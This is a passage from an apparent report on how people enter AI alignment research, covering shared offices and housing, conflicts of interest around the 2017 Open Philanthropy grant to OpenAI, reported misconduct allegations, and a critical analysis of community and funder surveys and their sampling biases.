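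Other invitation-only events are for people who already have influence. The Curve brings AI company executives, safety activists, funders, politicians and journalists to Berkeley every autumn. Pariser (2026), in *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, describes a few hundred guests who seemed cheerful on the surface, with "fear and dread bordering on panic" underneath. He guesses that the median age of the researchers and company staff was about 30. An undergraduate would have little chance of an invitation, but engineers from AI companies could meet people there who work on safety elsewhere.

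### Shared offices

People who share an office can talk over lunch every day, rather than only for a weekend as at a retreat. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, opened the Lightcone Offices in Berkeley in 2021 for people working on AI risk and related problems. It closed them in March 2023, partly because of doubts about the effects of the community it was helping to grow. Lightcone also bought a former inn in the city and turned it into Lighthaven, a campus with meeting rooms, gardens and bedrooms that it rents out for conferences and residential programmes.

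There is little evidence that many researchers regard the Lightcone Offices as decisive for their careers. In the 2023 funder survey, 15 of 329 respondents listed Lightcone among their four main influences, and 12 of those 15 named LessWrong in particular, so at most a handful can have meant the offices. However, few respondents were still newcomers when the offices were open, and someone who found a job by talking to a colleague there might name the colleague instead.

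Constellation, also in Berkeley, is the larger research centre today. It provides space for several organisations and individual researchers, and has run the Astra Fellowship, a visiting fellows programme and workshops. Asya values the "dense concentration" of experienced people there, and thinks the centre could do more to bring in policymakers and AI company staff. The fellowships make it easier for an outsider to get a desk. Otherwise, a newcomer mostly needs a job with one of the resident organisations or a friend who works at one.

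England has similar places. CEA operates Trajan House, an office building in Oxford, and Coefficient Giving lists LISA, a shared London office for AI safety researchers, among its team's biggest grantees. The offices differ in who may use them and how much they cost, but they all bring together staff from small nonprofits, so a researcher whose project loses its funding can hear of another opening before it is advertised.

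### Group houses and the hotel in Blackpool

A group house is a home that several unrelated adults rent or own together. Rationalists and effective altruists have set up many of them in and around Berkeley, where rents are high. Some residents chose housemates for their work on AI, and others wanted to live with friends. For someone moving to California on a small grant, a room in a group house is cheaper than a flat and means living with people who know the field.

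No one has counted the people who began alignment research because of where they lived, and doing so would be hard. The residents of the best-known shared house included two OpenAI researchers and the head of an organization that later funded OpenAI, but they were already well established when they lived there. The house's history shows how closely leading figures lived together, but not how they entered the field. Transformer reports that some researchers in effective altruist and rationalist circles live with, date and talk online only with one another, but it doesn't estimate how many.

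In 2018 an effective altruist bought a hotel in Blackpool, a seaside town in the north of England with some of the country's cheapest property, far from any AI company. The EA Hotel originally gave its guests free room and board, so a person with no salary could spend months there learning machine learning without using up their savings. Most of the evidence about what guests did next is anecdotal. Some would have studied anyway, with a part-time job or in a parent's spare room, and the hotel gave them more time to do it. Its effect was probably largest for people with neither savings nor a family able to support them.

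### How living and working close together speeds up entry

Cheap housing helps people afford to try alignment research. A doctoral student who spends a summer on it gives up a paid internship at a technology company, and free or shared accommodation offsets some of the lost income. Through daily contact with researchers, newcomers also learn things that rarely appear in papers, such as which problems others have tried and failed to solve and which team is about to hire. They also build a reputation among people who make hiring decisions.

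Employers benefit from this because vetting strangers takes time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for his new team, told Transformer that "it's just so much easier" with someone he already knows. He described an unknown applicant as "literally a random person from the internet". A small nonprofit may have only one researcher who can judge technical work, and reviewing applications takes time from that researcher's own projects. A five-minute conversation with a trusted colleague who has shared an office with the candidate can replace several rounds of tests.

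Assessing applicants through personal contacts saves time, which people who expect very powerful AI within a few years value highly, but it puts applicants without contacts at a disadvantage. If two people are equally able and only one has been to the retreats, the one who stayed in Nairobi or at a university physics department has to spend weeks proving what the other's friends can confirm in a sentence. The organisation may never learn that it passed over somebody better. Open fellowships, work tests and help with travel reduce this problem. At the 2025 London conference, people used about 98% of the travel support that CEA approved, up from 70–75% in the past, after staff tried to direct the money to those who could not otherwise have come.

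Vouching also spreads mistakes. Five people may recommend the same candidate because all five heard good things from one housemate, and an employer who treats these as five independent opinions will be too confident in the candidate.

### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

The best-documented conflict of interest from shared living concerns Open Philanthropy's grant of $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit little more than a year old. *OpenAI — General Support*, which Open Philanthropy published in March 2017, explains the grant at length. OpenAI would receive $10 million a year for three years. Holden Karnofsky, then executive director of Open Philanthropy, was to join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its work on safety and governance.

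Near the end, the page discloses that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

Open Philanthropy gave reasons for its grant to OpenAI that were unrelated to friendship. It considered OpenAI and DeepMind the two organisations that best combined advanced research, top researchers and an explicit aim of building transformative AI. It hoped that a close partnership would encourage alignment research inside OpenAI, make the subject more respectable, and improve "career options" for people who wanted to work on it. The grant was therefore also a form of field-building, since some researchers who would never have joined MIRI could work on safety at a well-known AI company.

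Open Philanthropy also presented the existing "informal relationships" between the two staffs as an advantage, because they would make communication easier. This was reasonable, since someone who has lived with a researcher for a year has unusually good evidence about what that researcher cares about. But the same person will find it awkward to conclude that the researcher's employer is reckless, and the case for the grant relied on this kind of judgement, namely that OpenAI's leaders seemed "highly value-aligned with us". Open Philanthropy consulted its technical advisers before deciding but did not specify which ones. It did not report that Karnofsky, Amodei or Christiano had stepped back from the discussions. OpenAI's staff reviewed the page before it went online.

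This does not prove that the ties changed the decision. Outsiders know about them only because Open Philanthropy published them, which many funders would not have done. Its practice has since changed, and its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* now requires staff who investigate a grant to disclose relevant relationships internally. Those who approve the grant take these relationships into account. Open Philanthropy argues that it would lose some of its best opportunities if it refused every grant with a personal connection. Internal disclosure protects the privacy of employees and their partners and may make them more candid, but it also prevents outsiders from checking how often such connections arise.

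The ties continued after the grant. Dario Amodei is now chief executive of Anthropic and distances himself from effective altruism. Daniela Amodei is the company's president, and Karnofsky, now her husband, works there too. According to Transformer, Christiano is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving.

### When work, home and romance overlap

People in many professions marry colleagues. Transformer points out that academics do it so often that they call the difficulty of finding two jobs at one university the "two-body problem". Its sources thought that people in AI safety generally handle the conflicts these relationships create in good faith. But AI safety is a smaller field, and researchers may depend on the same few people for their salary, their next grant, their home and most of their friendships.

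Suppose Lena, the invented vision researcher, moves to Berkeley for her job at the safety nonprofit and rents a cheap room in a colleague's house. The colleague's partner assesses grant applications, and another housemate organises a retreat that Lena hopes to attend. If the colleague begins to harass her, she could lose her room by reporting him, and she might also worry about her next grant. Everyone involved might treat her fairly, but she has to decide whether to report him before she knows that. She would have less to lose if she worked at a large university and her landlord had no connection to her job.

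Leaving for intellectual reasons can be hard in the same way. A resident who comes to think that the risk from AI is small, or that their employer is making it worse, may have to look for new work and new friends at the same time. Some will keep their doubts to themselves, so their housemates will hear less disagreement than exists.

In February 2023, TIME magazine reported allegations by seven women of sexual misconduct in the effective altruism movement, ranging from harassment and coercion to assault. Several blamed the mixing of professional and private life. One said an influential man, whose role included steering promising students toward sought-after jobs, had arranged for her to fly to Britain for an interview. She said she then found she was to stay in his home, where he made a sexual remark to her. The next month, Bloomberg Businessweek published accounts by women in the Bay Area's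 rationalist community who described harassment and abuse. Some said others had played down their complaints.

CEA's community health team said it had already known of some of the cases in TIME's article and had acted on them, in some instances by barring people from events. Later that February, a trustee of Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed CEA, acknowledged being the man in the interview account, apologised and resigned from the board. Effective Ventures commissioned an outside law firm to investigate.

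The interview account describes a man who had influence over both a young woman's career and where she slept. Journalists' interviews cannot establish how common misconduct is, or whether it is more common than in other young, mostly male professions. A count of complaints would be least likely to include the people with the most to lose by speaking.

CEA still employs staff to handle such problems, and some of them attend its conferences as contact people. Dating at these events remains a delicate subject even among the organisers. One who met his wife at an EA Global in 2019 wrote in the anniversary collection that he should perhaps "add caveats here about dating people at professional events". CEA can turn applicants away from a conference, but it can't exclude anyone from a private house in Berkeley, where the landlord, the employer and the person who would hear a complaint may all be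 friends.

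## Surveys of the communities: where members first heard of the ideas

Organisers know most about the people who took their course or worked in their office. Surveys of a whole community also reach members who arrived by other routes, including many with no plans to work on AI. LessWrong users have surveyed themselves since 2009 and effective altruists since 2014, and both surveys include a question about how people found the community.

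### Who answers the EA Survey

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charities and funders, runs the EA Survey every year or two. The latest published results are from 2024, when 2,078 people took part, down from over 3,500 in 2022. In 2025 the researchers said they planned to run the next full survey in 2026.

Nobody has a complete list of effective altruists, so the researchers cannot draw a random sample. They depend on people and organisations to share the survey link. In 2024, 29.4% of respondents reached the survey through a direct email, 18.5% through 80,000 Hours and 14.6% through Astral Codex Ten, the successor to the blog Slate Star Codex. The researchers suspect that less engaged members are less likely to respond, but they cannot check this.

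Of those who answered, 68.8% were men and 75% were White. Their median age was 31, and more than half had full-time jobs. Half had got involved by age 24, when a future machine learning researcher might be starting a doctorate.

### First contact with effective altruism

Respondents choose one answer when asked where they first heard of effective altruism. The three most common answers in 2024 were someone they knew (17.9%), 80,000 Hours (15.8%) and something they had read, such as a book or a blog post (12.7%). The categories overlap, since a person who learned of 80,000 Hours from a friend could name either as the source.

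80,000 Hours has grown the most as a source. About 3–5% of respondents named it in 2014 and 2015, compared with 24.6% of the most recent group to get involved. Personal contact had also been rising, and *EA Survey 2022* (Sleegers and Moss) reports it at 22.6%, but it fell back in 2024.

By contrast, LessWrong's share fell from 39.1% of respondents in 2014, when it was the largest source, to single digits by 2024. The number of people who named it seems to have fallen too. About 860 people gave their gender in the 2014 survey, so 39.1% would be roughly 340 people. In 2024, 7.7% of men and 3.6% of women named LessWrong, about 120 people in all, from a much larger sample.

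Some of this may come from where the organisers advertised. LessWrong's *Surveys*, a list of posts about polls of the site's users and related communities, includes a post about the first EA Survey in May 2014 and invitations to the 2015, 2018, 2019 and 2020 surveys, but none for 2022 or 2024. The list may be incomplete, but if LessWrong's readers heard less about the later surveys, their share of the sample would fall even if as many of them were still becoming effective altruists.

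Readers of *EA Survey 2022* suggested other explanations. A website may recruit best in its early years because it reaches the people most open to its ideas first. One commenter guessed that LessWrong users had come to dislike the spaces run by the Centre for Effective Altruism, where they would have seen the survey. None of these explanations implies that LessWrong matters less to alignment research, since its readers could go straight into the field without calling themselves effective altruists.

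### What helped people get involved

The researchers also ask what was important for getting involved, and respondents can choose as many options as they like. The median respondent who chose any picked three. In 2024, 59.2% chose 80,000 Hours, 45% personal contact with effective altruists and 34.2% GiveWell. LessWrong fell from 44.1% in 2014 to around 20% by 2017 and has stayed near that level, even though few respondents now first hear of the movement there.

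The answers differ greatly between highly engaged members and the rest:

| Important for getting involved, 2024 | Highly engaged | Less engaged |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | 62.1% | 55.8% |
| Personal contact | 60.9% | 26.5% |
| EA group | 40.5% | 19.0% |
| GiveWell | 30.9% | 38.2% |
| EA Global | 24.9% | 3.3% |
| EAGx | 23.4% | 4.6% |

Highly engaged members were more than seven times as likely to credit EA Global. This could be because conferences turn mild interest into commitment or because committed people go to conferences. The second explanation is hard to dismiss because EA Global's organisers choose attendees partly for what they are already doing.

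A commenter on the 2022 results, which showed a similar pattern, thought the comparison might be circular. Respondents rate their own engagement on a five-point scale, and the description of the second-highest level gives "attending an EA Global conference" as an example. Anyone who has attended one might choose that level for that reason alone.

The researchers replied that the wording probably explains little of the gap. In the 2020 survey, around 45% of highly engaged respondents had never attended an EA Global, and 31.6% of those who had attended were not highly engaged. The scale lists local group events as an example of moderate engagement, which the researchers count as low, yet highly engaged respondents also credit groups far more often than less engaged ones do. More members have read a book about effective altruism than have attended a group, but more credit groups than books,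 so people evidently don't credit everything they have come across. This is a good answer to the charge of circularity, but it does not show whether the conferences made people more engaged.

### How much depends on who shared the link

People who reach the survey through an 80,000 Hours newsletter are unusually likely to have first heard of effective altruism from 80,000 Hours. To measure this effect, the researchers excluded everyone 80,000 Hours had referred to the survey. The share of respondents who first heard of effective altruism from 80,000 Hours fell from 15.8% to 11.5%, and the organization dropped from second to third among sources of first contact. The share who said 80,000 Hours was important for getting involved fell from 59.2% to 53.2%, still the highest of any factor.

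These figures imply that about a third of the respondents referred by 80,000 Hours had first heard of effective altruism there, three times the rate among everyone else. The lower percentages found by leaving these respondents out are not necessarily more accurate, because some of them are effective altruists who really did come in through 80,000 Hours and would belong in a perfect sample. The check shows how much the result depends on one source of respondents, and 80,000 Hours remains important either way.

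The figures for Astral Codex Ten change more when the people it referred to the survey are excluded. Its share of first contacts drops from 8.4% to 4.6%, and the share who found it important for getting involved drops from 25.4% to 16.8%. Its share of first contacts was 4.4% in 2022, so the apparent doubling in two years may be due in large part to the blog's readers seeing the survey link.

### How many came through deliberate outreach

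The researchers read 1,196 written answers about first contact and sorted them by whether effective altruists had gone looking for the person:

- Active outreach covers direct promotion, such as advertisements, student groups, and talks or podcasts by prominent effective altruists. It accounted for 373 answers, or 31.2%.
- Passive outreach means that someone found material effective altruists had made without anyone promoting it to them, for instance by searching for "effective careers". There were 287 such answers, or 24%.
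- Neither applied to the other 44.8%, who had heard of the movement from a friend, for example, or read about it in an ordinary newspaper.

The categories overlap. A publisher may have promoted a book that someone found by chance, and many people mentioned several influences. The researchers counted friends under "neither". Some of those friends were presumably trying to interest the person in effective altruism, but the researchers treated such conversations as the background growth of a social network. A broader definition of outreach would raise its share above 55%.

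About half of the people who first heard of the movement through 80,000 Hours had found the organization passively. One of the researchers expected its old articles to keep bringing people in through searches, so that its share of first contacts would fall by less than 30% by the next survey despite its decision to concentrate on AGI. A commenter was less sure, arguing that someone who searches for an ethical career and finds mostly advice about AI may leave.

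### LessWrong's own surveys

LessWrong's census is smaller and more informal. A volunteer who organises rationalist meetups has run it in recent years. It received 3,083 responses in 2016, 61 in 2020, 558 in 2023 and 279 in 2024. The organiser attributes the 2024 drop to having publicised it less. The latest results LessWrong lists are from the 2024 census, published in March 2025. Another census ran from December 2025 to January 2026, but LessWrong does not list its results.

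In 2024, 41 of the 267 people who gave a profession (15.4%) worked or studied in AI, almost the same share as in 2023 (15.6%). Far more (36.7%) did practical computing work such as programming, and the organiser noted that the two categories are getting harder to tell apart.

The census had no category for AI safety jobs. The closest question was whether people considered themselves members of an AI alignment community, and 62 of 260 said yes, while another 75 said "sorta". The 62 probably include people who follow the subject closely but do other work, and some of the 41 AI workers may not work on safety, so neither number can be used as a count of alignment researchers.

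The most common route to the site was *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan fiction:

| How respondents found LessWrong | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* | 28.5% | 21.9% |
| Slate Star Codex or Astral Codex Ten | 16.3% | 17.3% |
| A friend | 11.1% | 12.7% |
| A link on another blog | 9.6% | 10.4% |
| A search engine | 7.5% | 8.5% |
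| An effective altruism site | 4.0% | 5.0% |

The story still attracts people long after Yudkowsky finished it. Of the 42 respondents in 2024 who had joined within the past year, eight came through it and nine through Scott Alexander's blogs, Slate Star Codex and Astral Codex Ten. Only about five people in the 2024 EA Survey named the story when asked which book, article or blog post had introduced them to effective altruism, though others mentioned it after choosing LessWrong as their source.

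Few rationalists seem to come from effective altruism, but a large part of the early effective altruism movement came from LessWrong. The two communities still overlap a good deal. In the 2024 census, 26% of respondents called themselves members of the effective altruism community and another 30.6% said "sorta".

Of 268 respondents to the census question about work, 34 had found a job or an employee through the LessWrong community at least once, and 17 more thought it might have been a factor. The question covered jobs of any kind. The respondents were unusually active users. More than a quarter had written something that reached the site's front page, which the organiser did not believe was true of users in general. The typical reader has therefore probably had less help from the site in finding work.

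### From joining a community to working on alignment

The EA Survey and the LessWrong census record how people joined a community, which may have happened years before they took any interest in alignment. Among the 111 EA Survey respondents in 2024 who named a book that introduced them to effective altruism, the most common answers were William MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* and two books by Peter Singer, *The Life You Can Save* and *The Most Good You Can Do*. Singer is best known in the movement for his arguments about global poverty. A reader persuaded by those arguments to give to charity would still have needed another reason to become an alignment researcher.

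Earlier analyses by Rethink Priorities suggested that around 60% of respondents who prioritised the long-term future had once favoured a different cause. Most work on AI risk falls within this long-term category. These respondents encountered effective altruism before they were persuaded about AI.

Interest in the subject is also much more common than work on it. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that about 70% of respondents in 2024 rated AI risks as a top or near-top priority, and that highly engaged members rated them higher than others did. But only 18.5% of respondents, fewer than 400 people, named research as their main career strategy, and that figure covers every cause from malaria to insect welfare. The published results do not separate out alignment researchers.

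Estimating how many alignment researchers come from each source would require knowing what share of the people from that source go on to do alignment research. Suppose that 160 members of a community first heard of it through 80,000 Hours and 60 through LessWrong. If, to use invented rates, one in twenty of the first group and one in five of the second became alignment researchers, 80,000 Hours would supply eight and LessWrong twelve. A source that brings in fewer members can therefore supply more researchers. LessWrong's readers include many programmers and people already interested in AI, so its rate could well be higher than that of 80,000 Hours.

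Surveys of the two communities leave out researchers who never joined either. Someone might do alignment research for years without identifying as an effective altruist or seeing a link to the survey. Including such people would mean starting from alignment researchers, for instance by contacting safety teams and people who have published papers in the field, and asking when they first took the problem seriously and what work they were doing at the time. Coefficient Giving has surveyed people working in or near the field. Measuring how well each route recruits machine learning researchers would also require data on those who met the ideas in the same way but continued with other work.

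Another approach would be to follow the same people over time. Just over 90% of EA Survey respondents in 2022 and 2024 logged in or gave an email address, which lets the researchers match their answers between years. But about 77% of the 2022 respondents who could have been matched did not reappear in 2024. Someone who had left the movement for a busy job on an AI company's safety team could easily be among them.

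## Surveys of people working in or near the field

In 2020 and 2023, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) surveyed people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, about what had shaped their careers. Its staff wanted to know whether the programmes they funded had made a difference, and they chose the respondents partly through their own contacts. The results cover people in policy, biosecurity and community-building as well as alignment researchers.

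### Whom Open Philanthropy invited in 2020

The 2020 survey was about longtermist work, which aims to improve the long-term future, mostly by reducing the risk of catastrophes. Open Philanthropy staff asked well-connected advisers in fields such as technical AI safety and biosecurity to recommend people whose careers looked especially valuable. As a rough standard, staff told advisers to recommend someone if they would give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to prevent that person from being barred from the field. Staff also looked for people who had come to their notice since mid-2017 and who knew the movement's ideas or members well enough not to find such a personal survey strange.

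Open Philanthropy invited 242 people and 217 answered, a response rate of about 90%, which is high for a survey that probably took a typical respondent three hours. Each respondent could take $200 or have it donated to charity.

In *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*, Rose (2021) sorted respondents by the work they seemed to be heading for, with categories including technical AI work, AI policy, and building the effective altruist and rationalist communities. About 15% had clear interests in two or more areas, so the choice of category was often debatable. Many respondents were young and had not settled on a career. About 39% had a doctorate or were working towards one, and 61% had studied at one of 15 leading universities. The main results on influence combine all these groups, so they don't show whether alignment researchers and policy staff arrived by different routes.

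Open Philanthropy also gave every respondent a private score for how much good it expected their career to do, and used the scores to weight a second version of the results. A person with a score of 200 counted as much as two people with scores of 100. The two versions were usually similar, but OpenAI did much better in the weighted one because its employees tended to have high scores and to say that their employer had increased their impact. The scores depend on the rater's views about AI, as did those 80,000 Hours once gave to careers.

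### How respondents divided the credit

Respondents first listed anything since the age of 11 that had increased the good they expected to do, compared with people of similar ability and background. They then picked the four most important items. This produced 867 answers, many of which had nothing to do with either movement, such as a supportive family or an open-minded temperament.

Only about 38% of the answers named a specific person or one of the organisations, pieces of writing and discussion groups that Open Philanthropy was studying. The survey's best-known result, that organisations received about 40% of the credit and specific people 30%, describes this 38%. As shares of all 867 answers, the figures are much smaller:

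| What respondents named | Share of the 38% | Approximate share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 40% | 15% |
| Specific people they had dealt with directly | 30% | 12% |
| Books, blog posts and other content | 15% | 6% |
| Meetup groups and discussion platforms | 10% | 4% |

The shares are rounded, so they do not add up exactly. Another 11% or so of all answers credited the communities in more general terms, for example "conversations with EAs". Open Philanthropy estimated that 45–50% of all answers were clearly related to effective altruism or neighbouring ideas. It had picked the respondents for their promise in this kind of work, and they knew who was asking and why, but about half of the main influences they named on their lives had no clear link to those ideas.

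Organisations and people are also harder to separate than the percentages suggest. When a respondent credited a call with an 80,000 Hours adviser, Rose split the credit equally between 80,000 Hours and the adviser. Some individuals received as much credit for their advice and introductions as some organisations did.

Later in the survey, respondents rated a list of 34 organisations, pieces of writing and discussion platforms. An item scored one point for each person it had slightly helped, three for each it had helped and ten for each it had helped a lot, and lost the same amounts for hindering people. By this and the other measures, organisations received 60–70% of the credit, written work 20–30%, and groups and platforms 10–20%. These shares are higher partly because "specific people" was not one of the options.

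The highest-scoring items received about 40 times as many points as the lowest, and none received more than 10% of the total. Before the survey, staff had thought it plausible that a few programmes would be over 100 times as influential as the rest. The scoring may have understated the difference, since an influence that changed someone's life received only ten times as many points as one that helped slightly.

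The list affected the answers. Open Philanthropy itself came first or second when respondents chose from the list, but 13th or 15th when they had to think of influences for themselves. Local effective altruism groups ranked much higher without the list, coming first or tying for first with 80,000 Hours. Rose also checked 50 respondents in detail and found that about 20% contradicted themselves by naming one organisation, text or group among the most important influences of their lives, then preferring a different one when they saw the list. Rose trusted the answers chosen from the list less, because people asked whether an organisation had helped them may instead answer whether they like it.

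University groups received 64% of the points that went to groups, and those at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard together received 44%. Rose found that weighting raised these figures to 76% and 53%. These four universities had some of the oldest groups, while several other leading universities had none until 2016 or later. Some respondents had founded or run the groups they credited, so they would have been unusually committed already.

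### How they first met the ideas

Half of the respondents who gave an age had first heard of effective altruism or related ideas by the age of 20, and 27% by 18. When Open Philanthropy asked for the best age to first hear of them, the average answer was 16. Many wished they had known about the ideas before choosing what to study at university, though these respondents were people the ideas had persuaded.

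Another person played some part in the first contact of 79 of the 217 respondents (36%), including cases where a friend only recommended something to read. The share was about ten percentage points lower when counting only cases where the relationship was central. Open Philanthropy found that no individual had introduced more than two respondents, so the pattern looks more like many separate friendships than the work of a few recruiters.

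At least 13 respondents described finding two parts of the network separately, such as LessWrong and GiveWell, and only later learning that they were connected. Others started with *Wait But Why*, a popular blog that had published long articles on superintelligence and on choosing a career. About 4% first heard the ideas in a class at school or university. All of these classes were in philosophy except one, which was in computer science. Machine learning courses evidently introduced very few respondents to the subject. Most respondents had met the ideas by about 2015.

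Respondents typically came to the advisers' attention two to four years after first contact. Like many people in the EA Survey, they may have taken up AI only during those years. The median age of 20 therefore does not show when alignment researchers first became interested in alignment.

### Negative reactions to rationalist organisations and writing

Rose classed ten of the 34 listed items as rationalist or close to it. Respondents were more likely to feel negatively about these than about the rest, and to say they had been a hindrance. But some rationalist items were very popular, and the item with the lowest share of positive reactions was not one of the ten.

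The same items could still be very influential. In *Introduction & Takeaways*, Rose placed Yudkowsky's writing among the strongest influences in the survey, alongside 80,000 Hours, CEA, local groups, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, and the writings of Bostrom and Singer. LessWrong and the Center for Applied Rationality were in a second tier that did well on some measures and less well on others. A forum can bring one person into the field and irritate another who may also go on to work in it.

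The survey probably understates the irritation. Rose points out that the respondents would not have included anyone put off entirely by the ideas. A doctoral student who read a few LessWrong posts in 2016, disliked the tone and went back to computer vision, for example, would not have been surveyed. The instructions encouraged frank criticism, but staff at Open Philanthropy could see who had given each answer, and some respondents may have hoped for grants from the organization.

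### The 2023 survey

Coefficient Giving published results from its second survey in 2026, in Asya's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, alongside several personal accounts. The 329 respondents included employees of AI companies, staff of technical, policy and field-building organisations, and people early in their careers who seemed promising. They wrote down the four most important influences on their careers without choosing from a list:

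| Influence | Respondents who named it | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| A university group | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| EA Global or EAGx conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| William MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Peter Singer's writing | 14 | 4% |
| LessWrong | 12 | 4% |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Toby Ord's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Scott Alexander's writing | 9 | 3% |
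| MATS | 6 | 2% |

University groups and 80,000 Hours rank highest in this survey, as they did in the unprompted answers from 2020. But the same funder chose the respondents for both surveys and may have surveyed some people twice, so the second survey provides only limited confirmation of the first.

Asya describes the sorting of answers into categories as somewhat subjective, and the choice of categories affects the ranking. University groups are counted together, while each writer is counted separately. The six writers in the table received 101 mentions in total, more than the university groups, although some of these mentions may come from the same respondent. LessWrong received far fewer mentions than Yudkowsky, but many people read his essays there and had to decide whether to credit him or the site.

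If everyone gave four answers, there were 1,316 answers. The influences in Asya's full list account for about 426 of them, or roughly a third. The other answers named less common programmes or things like "my partner" and "inherent curiosity". That one-third share is close to the 38% of answers in 2020 that named a specific person or an item on Open Philanthropy's list.

Asya's main figure is the 60% of respondents who named something her team was funding. This is good evidence that these people remember the funded programmes as important, but weaker evidence that the money mattered, because the team supported so much of what already existed. If the team had started funding another popular conference a month before the survey, the 60% could have risen without anyone changing career.

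The data are also old for a field that has grown so quickly. They mostly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022, when MATS was just starting, so its six mentions are weak evidence of its importance now. Asya thinks that before 2023 many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism, and that newcomers now more often encounter AI safety directly. If she is right, respondents to the same survey today might give less credit to general effective altruism groups and more to AI safety courses.

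### The margin of error

Even a perfectly fair sample of 329 people would give slightly different results each time, depending on who happened to be in it. The usual way to express this is a 95% margin of error. For the 38 people who named EA Global or EAGx, the calculation has three steps:

1. The share is 38 ÷ 329 = 0.116, or 11.6%.
2. The standard error, which measures how much the share would typically vary between random samples, is √(0.116 × 0.884 ÷ 329) = 0.0176, or about 1.8 percentage points.
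3. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 3.5 points, so the range runs from about 8% to 15%.

If researchers drew many random samples and calculated a range from each, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true share. The one-person difference between the conferences and Yudkowsky's writing is far too small to be meaningful. The 16-person lead of university groups over 80,000 Hours could also easily be chance. But the survey has enough respondents to distinguish university groups, with 82 mentions, from LessWrong, with 12.

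This calculation assumes that everyone in the field was equally likely to take part. But Coefficient Giving did not choose people at random, and the resulting error could be much larger than 3.5 points.

### How the choice of respondents can distort the result

Suppose 1,000 people work in a field and 400 of them (40%) came through the effective altruist and rationalist networks. A funder knows many people in those networks, so it invites 30% of the 400 to a survey but only 10% of the other 600. That is 120 people who came through the networks and 60 who did not. If they all reply, network recruits will make up 67% of respondents.

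The funder would have overestimated the networks' share by 27 percentage points even though no one gave a false answer. A larger survey would not correct this. In a field of 10,000 people, the same invitation rates would produce 1,800 respondents and the same incorrect 67%, with a margin of error of only about two points.

The same sum can be done in reverse for the 60% of respondents in 2023 who named something the funder supported. The true share in the field depends on how much more likely such people were to end up in the sample:

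| How much likelier they were to be in the sample | True share that would produce a result of 60% |
|---|---|
| Equally likely | 60% |
| Twice as likely | 43% |
| Three times as likely | 33% |
| Five times as likely | 23% |

These ratios are only illustrations, because nobody has measured the real one, but people who had used the programmes were probably more likely to take part. Asya says staff found respondents ad hoc, partly through organisations that do field-building. In 2020, some of the advisers who suggested names worked at organisations on the list of 34. The invitation criteria also favoured people who already knew the movement, so an engineer who came to alignment from a robotics laboratory without ever meeting an effective altruist would probably not have been invited.

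The 2020 survey also favored people who had come to the funder's notice since mid-2017. This left out many of LessWrong's early readers, so the results may underestimate the site's effect on the field's founders. The survey missed most newcomers too, because the advisers did not yet know them. Most of the influences respondents reported seem to date from 2015 to 2018.

Because the response rate in 2020 was high, the answers represent the 242 invited people well, but those 242 may still differ from the rest of the field. Rose noticed that people on the edge of Open Philanthropy's social network seemed somewhat less likely to reply, which would tilt the results a little further toward people close to that network.

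Even a representative sample of everyone in the field would leave out the people who never entered it. In a 2023 survey, 38 people considered EA Global or EAGx one of their main influences. The survey would look the same whether 38 out of 100 attendees had changed careers, which would make the conferences extraordinarily effective, or 38 out of 10,000, which would make them much less so.

The funder asked advisers for names because staff wanted to compare programmes by their effect on the kind of person they hoped to recruit. Rose thought the 2020 respondents were a substantial fraction of all such people, and describes the results as one input among many for grant decisions. The method is sensible for that purpose, but it makes the percentages a poor description of alignment researchers in general, who include people whose work the funder does not know or does not value.

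### AE Studio's open survey

AE Studio, a for-profit company interested in neglected approaches to alignment, ran an open survey instead of inviting people it knew. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports answers from about 125 alignment researchers, almost all of whom found the survey through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum. AE Studio offered to donate $40 to charity for each eligible respondent. Alignment researchers were eligible if they had a grant.

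Most of the researchers were under 30, and men outnumbered women almost nine to one. About 40% had been in the field for two years or more. The questions dealt mainly with personality, moral values and opinions about the field. They don't help explain how people got into alignment research, but the argument over who answered them is relevant to any survey of that subject.

In the comments on AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, one LessWrong reader said they had given up on the survey because it was long and had compulsory questions that did not interest them. They guessed that busy, established researchers would have done the same, which would leave respondents who were more junior and less involved than "alignment researchers" suggests. AE Studio replied that around 80% of the sample were receiving funding for their work and about 75% had been doing it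 for more than a year. It added that the survey took about 15 minutes, so the $40 donation worked out to $160 an hour.

The reply shows that most respondents were doing alignment research. It does not fully answer the objection, because a recent graduate with a six-month grant and a senior scientist at an AI company both count as funded. But the field was young and growing fast in 2024, so a fair sample would also have included many junior people. Without a list of everyone in the field, neither side could settle whether the sample was fair.

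Where AE Studio advertised its survey limits what the results can show about how people enter the field more than the survey's length does. A researcher who read neither LessWrong nor the EA Forum was unlikely to see it. If AE Studio had asked whether respondents had any connection to the two communities, nearly all would have said yes, however common such connections are in the field at large. Respondents who named their employer came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Redwood Research and Carnegie Mellon University, among others. Google DeepMind was not on the list, though respondents could keep their employer private.

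AE Studio also surveyed about 250 effective altruists who did not work on alignment. They rated global health and animal welfare as more promising causes than AI risk. On the EA Forum version of *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a researcher from Rethink Priorities, which runs the larger EA Survey, disagreed that this was typical of the movement. In Rethink Priorities' data, more than 500 employees of effective altruist organisations ranked AI risk and biosecurity highest, as did over 800 people working directly on a cause.

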